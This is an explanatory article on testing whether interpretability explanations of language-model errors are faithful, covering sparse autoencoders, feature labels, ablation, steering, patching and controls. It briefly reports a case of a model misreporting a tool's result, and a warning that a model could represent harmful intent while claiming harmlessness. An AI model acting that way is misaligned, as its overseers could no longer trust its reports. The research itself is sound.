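# Faithfulness of interpretability-based explanations of model errors

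## What does it mean to explain a model's error by what happens inside it?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside trained neural networks, and one of its uses is diagnosing errors. When a language model gives a wrong answer or invents a fact, researchers search the numbers it computed along the way for a pattern associated with a recognisable concept, such as contradiction or deception, and offer that pattern as the reason for the error. Developers do this with their own commercial models. Anthropic, for example, experimented with several such methods in the assessment it published with its Claude Opus 4.6 model in February 2026. The assessment includes a case where the model misreported a tool's result.

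An explanation of this kind is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the output. Showing that it is faithful requires separate evidence, because a pattern can be present inside the model when it makes an error without helping to cause the error.

### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current models are transformers, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the computation in order. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward block transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block overwrites what it finds. Each adds its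 result to a running total:

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feedforward output}$$

Here $x_i^l$ is the vector at token $i$ after layer $l$. The running total is called the residual stream. The numbers the model computes at one layer for one token are called activations. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, while the model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token.

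After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token by a table called the unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The system then picks a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Every block adds its output to the same vector, so the logits are also a sum, and one can calculate how much each block directly raised or lowered a given word's logit. A block's indirect effects, through later layers that use its output, are harder to measure. Attention uses only the current and earlier positions, so nothing the model computes at a later token can affect what it computes at an earlier one.

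### Features and sparse autoencoders

A single number in the residual stream seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) states the working hypothesis that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space, and that it fits more directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap slightly. A feature is such a direction, or a unit that measures it.

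To find features, researchers commonly train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes in an activation vector $x$ and tries to rebuild it from a few entries in a long list. The first half, the encoder, computes how active each feature $i$ is:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(W^{enc}_i \cdot x + b^{enc}_i)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so most features are silent most of the time. The second half, the decoder, adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activity:

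$$\hat{x} = b^{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, W^{dec}_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights to reduce both the squared distance between $x$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and a penalty on the total activity of the features. Without the penalty, the SAE could spread every vector over thousands of features, and the list would be useless to a reader.

A toy case shows how three features can be packed into two dimensions as long as they rarely occur together. The directions are $(1, 0)$ for "contradiction", $(-0.5, 0.87)$ for "city names" and $(-0.5, -0.87)$ for "computer code". The encoder uses the same three vectors, with no biases. If the text contains only a contradiction of strength 2, the activation is $(2, 0)$. The encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder returns exactly $(2, 0)$. If a city name of strength 2 also appears, the activation becomes $(1, 1.73)$,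 the encoder and ReLU give 1, 1 and 0, and the decoder returns $(0.5, 0.87)$. The SAE identifies the right two features, but at half their strength.

Real SAEs are far larger, and they also miss some of what the model represents, so the true cause of an error may not be among their features. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was not captured by the features. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

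### How a feature gets its label

An SAE's features are numbered but not named. Nobody can read through millions of them, so a second language model usually names them. Researchers run a large body of text through the model under study, collect passages that activate a feature, mostly those that activate it strongly, and ask the second model for a short description. Descriptions are typically 10 to 20 tokens long, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). To score a description, researchers have a language model use it to predict how active the feature will be on other texts, then calculate the correlation between predicted and real activity.

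A label made this way rests on what sets the feature off. It carries no information about what the feature then does to the output. For that, researchers can look at the tokens the feature promotes. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, apply the unembedding matrix $W_U$ directly to a feature's direction $v_f$:

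$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

LayerNorm is a rescaling step that the model applies before its final layer of scores. The largest entries of $w$ belong to the tokens the feature promotes most. One feature activates on sentences about business and competition, but the tokens it promotes concern war. The feature makes sense only when both are considered together, as one about trade wars and bidding wars. Across features from four models, labels based on activating texts better predicted what activates a feature, while labels based on the output side better predicted what the model writes when someone amplifies the feature. The gaps were as large as 15–30%. A feature labeled "contradiction" from its activating texts is therefore one that contradictions activate, but its effect on the answer is still unknown.

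Labels can also misdescribe the texts that activate a feature. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a feature in Llama 3.1 labelled "references to coffee" that responds to the letters "coff", and so to "coffin". Another feature, whose label described exposure to hazards or influential experiences, activated strongly on a photographer's exposure settings. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that an automatic labeller had labelled as third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

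Features can be labelled more carefully, but this takes work. Templeton and colleagues suspected that one feature in Sonnet represented errors in code. They found that it activated on a misspelt variable name in Python, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in ordinary English. Most labels in public catalogues have not been tested this carefully.

### What counts as an error, and which "why" is at issue

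A model error is an output that is wrong by a stated standard. That standard comes from outside the model, such as from an answer key, the text a tool returned, or the facts about a person, so nothing in the model's activations marks the output as wrong. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions, where the standard is easy to write down. It computes a margin by subtracting the logit of the strongest wrong letter from the logit of the correct one. If the correct letter has a logit of 3.1 and the strongest wrong letter has 3.4, the margin is −0.3, so the model has made a narrow error.

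Other standards are more debatable. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and accepted only "Mary", so a continuation like "a stranger" would count as an error even though it is good English.

Asking why a model made an error can mean asking what in the input provoked it, what computation inside the model produced it, or what in training put that computation there. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that largely separate research communities have grown up around the three, although their techniques are much alike. One can change a word in the prompt, change a component of the network, or retrain without some of the data, and in each case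 see what happens to the output. (In the work on inputs, "feature" usually means a part of the input, which is a regular source of confusion.)

One of these questions can have a well-supported answer while the others stay open. Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested GPT-2 small on 300 sentences in which one of eight objects changes hands. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences about "the keys" and on 19 of the 255 about the other seven objects. When they regenerated the sentences with five random seeds, the failure rate for keys stayed between 75% and 93.3%, so there is little doubt about which input provokes the error. But these results don't explain how the network gets from "keys" to the wrong name, or what in its training data is responsible. Explanations that cite internal features answer the question about computation, and evidence about inputs cannot replace evidence about the computation.

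### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) draws the most important distinction here, between an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real grounds. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

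Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanations does not establish faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, because sensible-looking highlights would go with correct answers, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model produced its answers.

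Faithfulness and plausibility may tend to go together. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between them in explanations that models wrote of their own answers, though the sample was small and GPT-4o judged plausibility. This is some evidence that more plausible explanations are more faithful on average, but it gives little assurance that any particular plausible explanation is faithful.

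Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the definition leaves unclear what a model's "reasoning process" is and how to compare an explanation with it. They find that some earlier work assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way. This assumption is a poor fit for claims about internals because, as *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes, two models can behave identically while relying on radically different mechanisms. Researchers who study internal mechanisms instead call an explanation faithful if the features it names are causally linked to the behaviour and interventions confirm the link. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out. Both ideas seem right for features, so it makes sense to ask how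 much of an error a feature accounts for, and on which inputs.

Suppose someone pastes a bus timetable into a chat and asks when the last bus leaves on Sunday, adding that a friend says there is no Sunday service. The timetable gives 22:15 for Saturday and 18:40 for Sunday. The model answers 22:15 because it copied the time from the row above Sunday's. A researcher finds that a feature labelled "conflicting claims" was strongly active just before the model gave the time, and concludes that the conflict between the friend's remark and the timetable disrupted the model's reading. This explanation is plausible but false, even though the label is accurate and the feature was active at the right moment. If the friend's remark is deleted, the feature is no longer active, but the model still answers 22:15.

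Labels such as "deception" make this mistake more tempting. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different, and that a model might use a feature that represents harmful AI while explaining that its makers trained it to be harmless.

### Five roles for a feature active around an error

Up to a few hundred features are active on each token, so the label of at least one will nearly always suit the error. Picking the most active features is not a reliable way to choose among them. Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a sentence to complete with the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal (ablation) changed the answer most. The feature for the Los Angeles Lakers was one of the five that mattered most, but ranked 70th by activity. The researchers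 call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that the most active features are not always the most influential.

A feature that is active around an error can have any of five roles. The first four are easy to picture with the timetable.

- It causes the error. A feature for "Saturday" is active when it should not be, and attention uses it to select the row. Had it been at its usual level for a Sunday question, the answer would have been 18:40.
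- It detects the problem without affecting the output. The feature tracks the mismatch between the day in the question and the row in use, but no later step that settles the time depends on it.
- It registers the error afterwards. The feature becomes active only once "22:15" is already in the text. It cannot have contributed to those tokens, though it might lead to a correction in the next sentence.
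- It shares a cause with the error. The columns lost their spacing when the user pasted them in, and the jumble both activates a feature for uncertainty and sends attention to the wrong row. Such a feature could predict errors on hundreds of timetables, and switching it off would correct none of them.
- It responds to an unrelated word. In GPT-2 small, the feature that best separated failures from successes had the label "cryptographic keys". It was active on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes, because it responded to "the keys" in the sentence. When Moghadasi and Ghaderi set it to zero, accuracy on those sentences went from 6.7% to 4.4%, so removing it repaired nothing.

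These cases can overlap. In the GPT-2 case, the word "keys" both activates the feature and triggers the failure, so this is also an example of a shared cause. It differs in that the feature's label refers to cryptography, which is unrelated to the sentence. A feature can also detect a problem and contribute slightly to the outcome.

A record of activations cannot show that a feature caused an error, though it can sometimes rule this out, as when the feature first activates after the wrong word. Showing causation requires intervening on the feature and measuring what changes in the model, as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) states. Even if the output changes, the feature may not have caused the original error. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, show that steering, which means increasing or decreasing a feature's activation to alter the output,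 can push it far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text, where the effects may not reflect what the model does without intervention.

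## How do researchers test whether a feature causes an output?

Researchers change a feature's value while the model is running and check whether the output changes. They run the model on a prompt, stop at a chosen layer, overwrite the feature's value at one or more tokens, and let the remaining layers compute as usual. The weights, the prompt and everything the model computed before that layer stay the same, so any change in the output is an effect of the edit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues point out in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that this is almost the reverse of ordinary causal research, because the experimenter knows every connection in the system and can repeat a run at will, but most of the parts have no obvious meaning.

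A feature's association with an output is a poor predictor of what editing the feature will do. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) had Gemma-2-9B complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by a statistical measure of association with the answer. Setting the top-ranked feature to zero barely changed the probability. Setting the 23rd to zero raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large as the first.

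They picked this case afterwards as an illustration, but the pattern held across four model–SAE pairs. A linear probe, fitted to activity and outputs on ordinary prompts, correctly predicted the direction of change for only 17–35% of the ablations that had any effect. Predictions from the model's gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each activation, were right for 91–97%. The probe was fitted only to combinations of activations that ordinary prompts produce, and editing one feature alone usually creates a different combination.

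Results also depend on how the change in output is measured. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect answers. Probability is a cruder measure, because adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. Accuracy is cruder still, because a component can contribute a good deal without changing the answer from wrong to right.

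### Zero and mean ablation

The simplest test removes the feature. Nourbakhsh and colleagues write the edit as

$$r' = r + (\tau - a)\,d$$

where $r$ is the residual stream at a token, $a$ is the feature's activation there, $d$ is its decoder direction and $\tau$ is the value the researcher wants. Zero ablation uses $\tau = 0$. Mean ablation uses the feature's average over some set of inputs. The rest of the vector stays as it was, including whatever the SAE failed to capture.

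Suppose the "Saturday" feature in the bus-timetable case averages 3 on timetable questions but was at 9 just before the model gave the wrong time. Zero ablation sets the feature to 0, and mean ablation to 3. If the model then gives the correct time, 18:40, the mistake depended on the feature being at 9 rather than at the replacement value.

Zero can be a bad replacement value. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) removed attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention block, to study how GPT-2 small picks the right name in sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the drink. They got noisy results when they set a head's output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary output for a head, and later parts of the network may rely on the head's average output as a constant, so zeroing it can disrupt computations unrelated to the task. This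 is less of a problem for SAE features, most of which are already zero on most tokens, but it still applies to any feature that is nearly always active at the position being tested.

Mean ablation avoids that problem, but its result depends on which inputs are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. This average preserves what the sentences share, such as the fact that a head is outputting a name, and erases what varies, such as which name it is. If they had averaged over the original sentences, where one name always appears twice, the average would have kept the information that a name was repeated. The ablation would then have removed too little, because the model needs that information to do the task.

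### Steering

Steering adds a multiple of the feature's direction:

$$r' = r + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The prompt and the other directions stay fixed, though researchers often steer at many tokens at once. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) presents a steering tool for vision models whose control runs from −1, which switches a feature off, to 1, which doubles it. In one case, a model for skin images misclassified a melanoma because someone had overlaid the word "regular" on the picture. The feature that contributed most to the wrong answer responded to text, and switching it off restored the correct class.

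A positive result shows that changing the feature can control the output. That can be enough for a repair, but it is weaker evidence about the original error, because a large change can trigger later computations that the feature's ordinary values never do. Practitioners whom Labarta and colleagues interviewed also worried that repairs could affect other predictions, or could work for one image but fail to generalise.

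### Activation patching and interchange

Ablation and steering need only one prompt, while activation patching replaces activations from one prompt with those from another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one component's output with the saved version. If the logit for "Paris" rises and the logit for "Rome" falls, that component carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. Both sentences are in English and concern a location, so the test does not pick up the components that handle those facts. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead identify components that carry information about the language.

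The natural pair for studying an error is a prompt the model gets wrong and a nearly identical one it gets right. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's sentences would supply such pairs, since GPT-2 small usually fails when the object is "the keys" and succeeds when it is something else. The choice of pair limits what the test can find, because a component that behaves the same way on both sentences will not show up, even if the task depends on it.

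Researchers can patch in two directions. Copying values from the wrong-answer run into the right-answer run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, shows which components are necessary for the right answer. Copying values from the right-answer run into the wrong-answer run, called denoising, shows which components are sufficient to restore it. A late component's values already reflect the earlier computation that fed into it, so restoring the right answer by patching that component does not show where the error began.

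Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, apply the method to single SAE features. The effect of feature $a$ on a measure $m$ is

$$\text{IE} = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

where $do(\cdot)$ means forcing the feature to the value it had on the other prompt. Take "The teacher" and "The teachers", with $m$ as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". If $m$ is −2 on "The teacher" and rises to −0.5 when the feature takes its value from "The teachers", the effect is 1.5. A separate run for every feature would be too slow, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects by multiplying each feature's change in value by the gradient. The simplest version needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all the features together. It is accurate except in the earliest layers, where they average gradients at ten points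 between the two values.

In an interchange, researchers swap the value of a feature, or of a chosen set of features, between matched inputs. Some researchers use the term for patching in general. Che and Li use it for swaps in both directions between an input that shows a behaviour and one that does not. The rest of the residual stream at that point stays fixed, so a positive result shows that the difference in the feature's value accounts for some of the difference in behaviour. The swapped value comes from a real input, which keeps the feature within its natural range. Steering cannot guarantee this. The whole vector may still be one that no prompt would produce, because the rest of it comes from a different input. Swapping is still the better choice when a suitable pair of inputs exists. The guidance for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers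 during training, reserves zero ablation for cases where no such pair is available.

### The empirical contract

These methods support claims of different strength, which are easy to confuse. Che and Li separate four claims in what they call an "empirical contract" and state the evidence each one needs.

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Association | The feature's value differs between the two conditions | The difference recurs on new inputs, with the feature's location and the labels fixed in advance |
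| Control | Changing the feature changes the behaviour | The predicted effect appears at a value the researchers have verified and compared with the natural range |
| Sufficiency | The feature's natural value brings about the behaviour | The fraction of the natural difference that installation reproduces |
| Use | The model's own computation depends on the feature | The removal fraction or the rescue fraction, whichever is larger |

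The measurements start from pairs of inputs. The target input $c_1$ is one where the behaviour is more common, and the comparison input $c_0$ is a matched one where it is less common. To study an error, the target would be the input the model gets wrong. The feature's natural values on the two inputs are $Z_1$ and $Z_0$, and $Y(c, z)$ is the behaviour on input $c$ with the feature set to $z$. The natural contrast is the average difference in behaviour when nobody intervenes:

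$$\Delta_{\text{nat}} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\big]$$

Installation puts the target's value into the comparison input, and removal puts the comparison's value into the target input. Che and Li express both as fractions of the natural contrast:

$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_0, Z_1) - Y(c_0, Z_0)\big]}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}} \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y(c_1, Z_0)\big]}{\Delta_{\text{nat}}}$$

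Downstream rescue takes two edits. The researcher first changes something earlier in the network that alters both the feature and the behaviour on the target input. With that edit still in place, the researcher restores the feature to its natural value and measures how much of the behaviour returns. If $Y_U$ is the behaviour after the upstream edit and $Y_{U+R}$ is the behaviour after the restoration, then

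$$\rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{U+R} - Y_U\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[Y(c_1, Z_1) - Y_U\big]}$$

The denominator here is the effect of the upstream edit, which may be smaller or larger than the natural contrast.

Suppose a model declines to answer 10% of questions about names it knows and 70% of questions about names it does not. A researcher finds a feature that is more active on unknown names and runs all three tests on it, with these results.

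| Question about | Edit | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| A known name | None | 10% |
| A known name | Feature set to its value on the matched unknown name | 16% |
| An unknown name | None | 70% |
| An unknown name | Feature set to its value on the matched known name | 64% |
| An unknown name | Upstream edit | 20% |
| An unknown name | Upstream edit, with the feature restored | 45% |

The natural contrast is 70 − 10 = 60 points. Then:

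$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{16 - 10}{60} = 0.10 \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{70 - 64}{60} = 0.10 \qquad \rho_{\text{rescue}} = \frac{45 - 20}{70 - 20} = 0.50$$

The sufficiency strength is 0.10. The feature's value alone cannot produce the other 54 points of the contrast. The use strength is 0.50, the larger of 0.10 and 0.50.

Removing a feature can have little effect even when restoring it has a large one. Suppose a model declines whenever some other cue of unfamiliarity is present together with either this feature or a duplicate of it. Installing the feature for a known name doesn't make the model decline, because the other cue is missing, and removing the feature doesn't stop it from declining, because the duplicate is still there. If the upstream edit removes the feature and its duplicate but leaves the other cue, restoring the feature brings the behaviour back. The three fractions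 would then be 0, 0 and 1, and a looser version of this arrangement could produce the numbers in the table.

Che and Li report each fraction with a 95% interval and set no pass mark. They run the tests only if the interval for the natural contrast excludes zero, because a fraction is meaningless if the difference it is taken from may not exist. The fractions vary widely on real models. Two published features for known and unknown names accounted for little of the contrast under installation and removal, while a set of 147 grammar features accounted for nearly all of it.

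Each fraction also depends on how the researcher writes the value into the model. Researchers read a feature with the SAE's encoder but write it with the decoder, and the two need not match. For one feature, Che and Li found that adding 1 unit along the decoder direction raised the encoder's reading by only about 0.28, so they had to add about 3.5 times the change they wanted. If they hadn't checked the value the feature reached, they could have concluded that the feature had little effect when their edit was too small.

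### Why a null result does not clear a feature

Heimersheim and Nanda use two logic gates, OR and AND, to explain the main problem. Suppose either of two features is enough to send attention to the Saturday row of the timetable. A researcher who deletes them one at a time will see the model still answer 22:15 and conclude that neither matters. Removal tests can therefore miss redundant causes. Now suppose the error occurs only when both features are active. Deleting either one corrects the answer, but if an earlier edit has switched both off, restoring just one doesn't bring the error back, so restoration tests can miss causes that only work together. This is why Che and Li take the larger of the removal and rescue fractions, since either effect is evidence that the model uses a feature, even without the other.

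A null result can also come from editing too small a part of the computation. Che and Li tested a direction that controls whether Gemma refuses an instruction. Setting it to zero at one layer and one token lowered refusals by 5 percentage points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45.

Redundancy is common in real networks. Wang and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 small, which they called name movers, that copy the correct name to the output. After they removed these heads, other heads, which they called backup heads, began to do the copying. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The correct name's logit normally leads the other name's by 2.57, and removing the three name movers changes that lead by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much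 damage as the sum of their separate effects.

When part of a model is removed, later parts can compensate, an effect known as self-repair or the Hydra effect. McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers from a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late feedforward blocks, which normally push down the most likely token, pushed it down less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

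Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared how much a head directly adds to the correct token's logit with how much that logit falls when they remove the head. If a head adds 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3 through self-repair. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

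Part of the model's compensation for a removed head comes from the rescaling before the logits. Removing a head usually makes the model's final vector shorter, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide. Zero ablation can distort the rescaling most, which is another reason to avoid that method.

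Researchers disagree about what makes up the rest of self-repair. Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until something upstream fails. They prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in any test that edits one component of an otherwise intact model. They instead measure each candidate's ablation effect with the main components present and again with them removed, then rank candidates by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. The new method only works if someone has already identified the main components.

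Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing has to switch on. They had four models judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried a little over half of the verdict. They then moved those neurons in steps from their natural value (a dose $\lambda$ of 1), through a neutral midpoint (0), to their value on the opposite statement (−1). The contribution of a later component $r$ to the correct verdict followed a nearly straight line:

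$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ is called a counterweight. With an own value of 0.5 and a slope of −1.5, it subtracts 1.0 from the correct verdict in the intact model and adds 0.5 at the midpoint. The component follows the same rule throughout, but a researcher who sees only those two points would think it had changed its behavior to support the correct verdict. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

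This account fits the evidence well where Ahmad and colleagues tested it, and the fitted lines also predicted the results at intermediate doses that were not used to fit them. But they chose the 81 components for their connection to words for truth and falsity. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, so some backups may really be dormant. On either account, the change in the output after a single deletion can understate how much the deleted part contributed.

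Most of this evidence concerns heads, neurons and whole layers. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the same happens with features, though Che and Li suspect that it may have lowered some of their own removal and rescue results. If removing a feature doesn't change the output, researchers can therefore conclude only that the model could produce that output without the feature's usual value at that layer and token. To conclude more, they would need to remove likely substitutes along with the feature, edit more layers and tokens, or try a rescue.

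### Controls

A positive result can mislead too, because almost any edit to a model's activations changes its output a little. Researchers usually guard against this by making the same edit to random features, but these need to be active. Most of an SAE's features are inactive on any given token, and switching off an inactive feature does nothing, so even an irrelevant active feature would look important by comparison. Nourbakhsh and colleagues draw their random features from those active on the test questions and edit them in exactly the same way. When the claim is about a set of features, Che and Li compare it with random sets matched for the number of features and how often they are active.

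Control edits should also match the size of the real edit, because larger edits usually have larger effects. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) uses random directions and unrelated features, each scaled to the length of the real edit on every prompt. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) applies the idea to whole blocks of a vision model, using edits as large as the ablation but unrelated to what the block computed. Gong and colleagues used a stricter control. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal did about as much damage as removing the name movers, and kept 16. Removing these sets recovered the known backups with a score of only 0.40, so harm to the model alone does not explain the high score for the name movers.

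Researchers also need to test a feature on inputs they didn't use to choose it. In an SAE with 65,000 features, about 65 will pass a one-in-a-thousand test by chance. Nourbakhsh and colleagues search for features on roughly 60% of their questions, check them on another 20%, and intervene only on the rest. They also reword the prompts and reorder the answer options to screen out features that respond to the format or to a particular answer letter. Splitting the data does not help much if both parts share the same words. Che and Li wrote sentences with new nouns for their grammar test because the published test set reused the vocabulary that other researchers had used to pick the features.

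Researchers can test a feature at several strengths to see whether an effect occurs at values the feature naturally takes. Che and Li set one feature first to about the 95th percentile of its natural values and then to the much higher value used in steering. An effect that appears only at the higher value supports only the claim that the feature can be used to control the output. Ahmad and colleagues add that zero and mean ablation change a feature by different amounts on different prompts, so an average over prompts mixes large changes with small ones. Changing the feature by measured amounts within its natural range avoids this problem.

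Damage to the model is a particular danger when studying errors because it can look like a correction. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 3.1 and the wrong answer has 3.4. An edit that scrambles the computation and leaves both at 1.0 improves the correct answer's margin from −0.3 to 0, although the model now has no preference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this and recommend checking each answer's logit separately. Researchers can also look for side effects. In a small artificial model, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) compares the drop in the feature under test with the average change in all the others. In a full-sized language model, the equivalent is to check whether the edit hurts performance on unrelated tasks.

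Two further checks concern the experiment itself. First, if writing a feature's existing value back into the model changes the output, the procedure is faulty. Second, a positive control shows that the test can detect an effect where one exists. Che and Li used the refusal direction as their control. Setting it to its average value on prompts that the model refuses raised refusals by 29 percentage points on 100 new prompts, with a 95% interval from 18 to 39. If the same kind of edit to another feature then has almost no effect, an insensitive test is a less likely explanation.

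## What do features that respond to contradictions detect?

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features, lists one in GPT-2 small labelled "contradictory statements or situations". It is one of 24,576 features at layer 5. The tokens it promotes most are "contradictory", "conflicting" and "contradictions", although "twins" and "Shack" are also in its top ten. According to Neuronpedia, a similar feature at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, promotes much the same words, plus a fragment of computer code. The cleanest of the three is in the larger Gemma 3 27B. Its top tokens include "conflicting", "contradictory" and "inconsistent", along with the Chinese word for contradiction and the beginning of the Russian one. The Chinese and Russian words share no letters with the English ones, so this feature seems to represent a meaning rather than a spelling.

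The GPT-2 feature is active on 0.018% of tokens, or about one in 5,600. The two Gemma features are active on 0.646% and 0.622%, or about one in 160. At that rate, each Gemma feature would be active on about six tokens of a 1,000-token answer, whether or not the answer contained an error. Finding one of them active near an error is therefore weak evidence that the feature and the error are connected.

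Promoting the vocabulary of contradiction is also different from promoting a wrong answer. If a feature has activity $a$ and adds $w$ to a token's logit per unit of activity, its direct effect on the margin between the correct and the wrong token is roughly

$$\Delta\,\text{margin} = a\,(w_{\text{correct}} - w_{\text{wrong}})$$

In the bus-timetable case, the model has to choose between "18" and "22" as the start of the time. Suppose the feature has an activity of 5 and, per unit of activity, adds 1.2 to the logit of "conflicting" and 0.01 to the logit of each number. The logit of "conflicting" rises by 6, which may still leave it far below that of either number, and the difference between the two numbers' logits doesn't change. The feature could still influence the choice through later layers, for example by changing which row attention selects, but a list of the words it promotes doesn't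 show such effects.

### Three kinds of conflict

A feature that responds to contradictions might detect words about conflict, a conflict between two parts of the text, or a conflict between the text and what the model learned in training. These occur together in ordinary writing. For example, an article about two incompatible witness statements will probably contain the word "inconsistent", and one of the statements may also conflict with something the model learned. To determine which of the three a feature detects, researchers need prompts that differ in only one of these respects.

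In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) used short arithmetic problems whose solutions give a sum and then repeat the result in a sentence. The result can be wrong in either place.

| Solution | Do the stated results agree? | Is the sum right? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples. | Yes | Yes |
| 5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples. | No | Yes |
| 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples. | No | No |
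| 5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples. | Yes | No |

A feature that detects conflict within the text should be active on the second and third solutions. A feature that detects conflict with learned arithmetic should be active on the third and fourth. A feature that detects words about conflict should be inactive on all four but active on a sentence such as "The teacher found no contradictions in Jane's homework."

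### Words or meaning?

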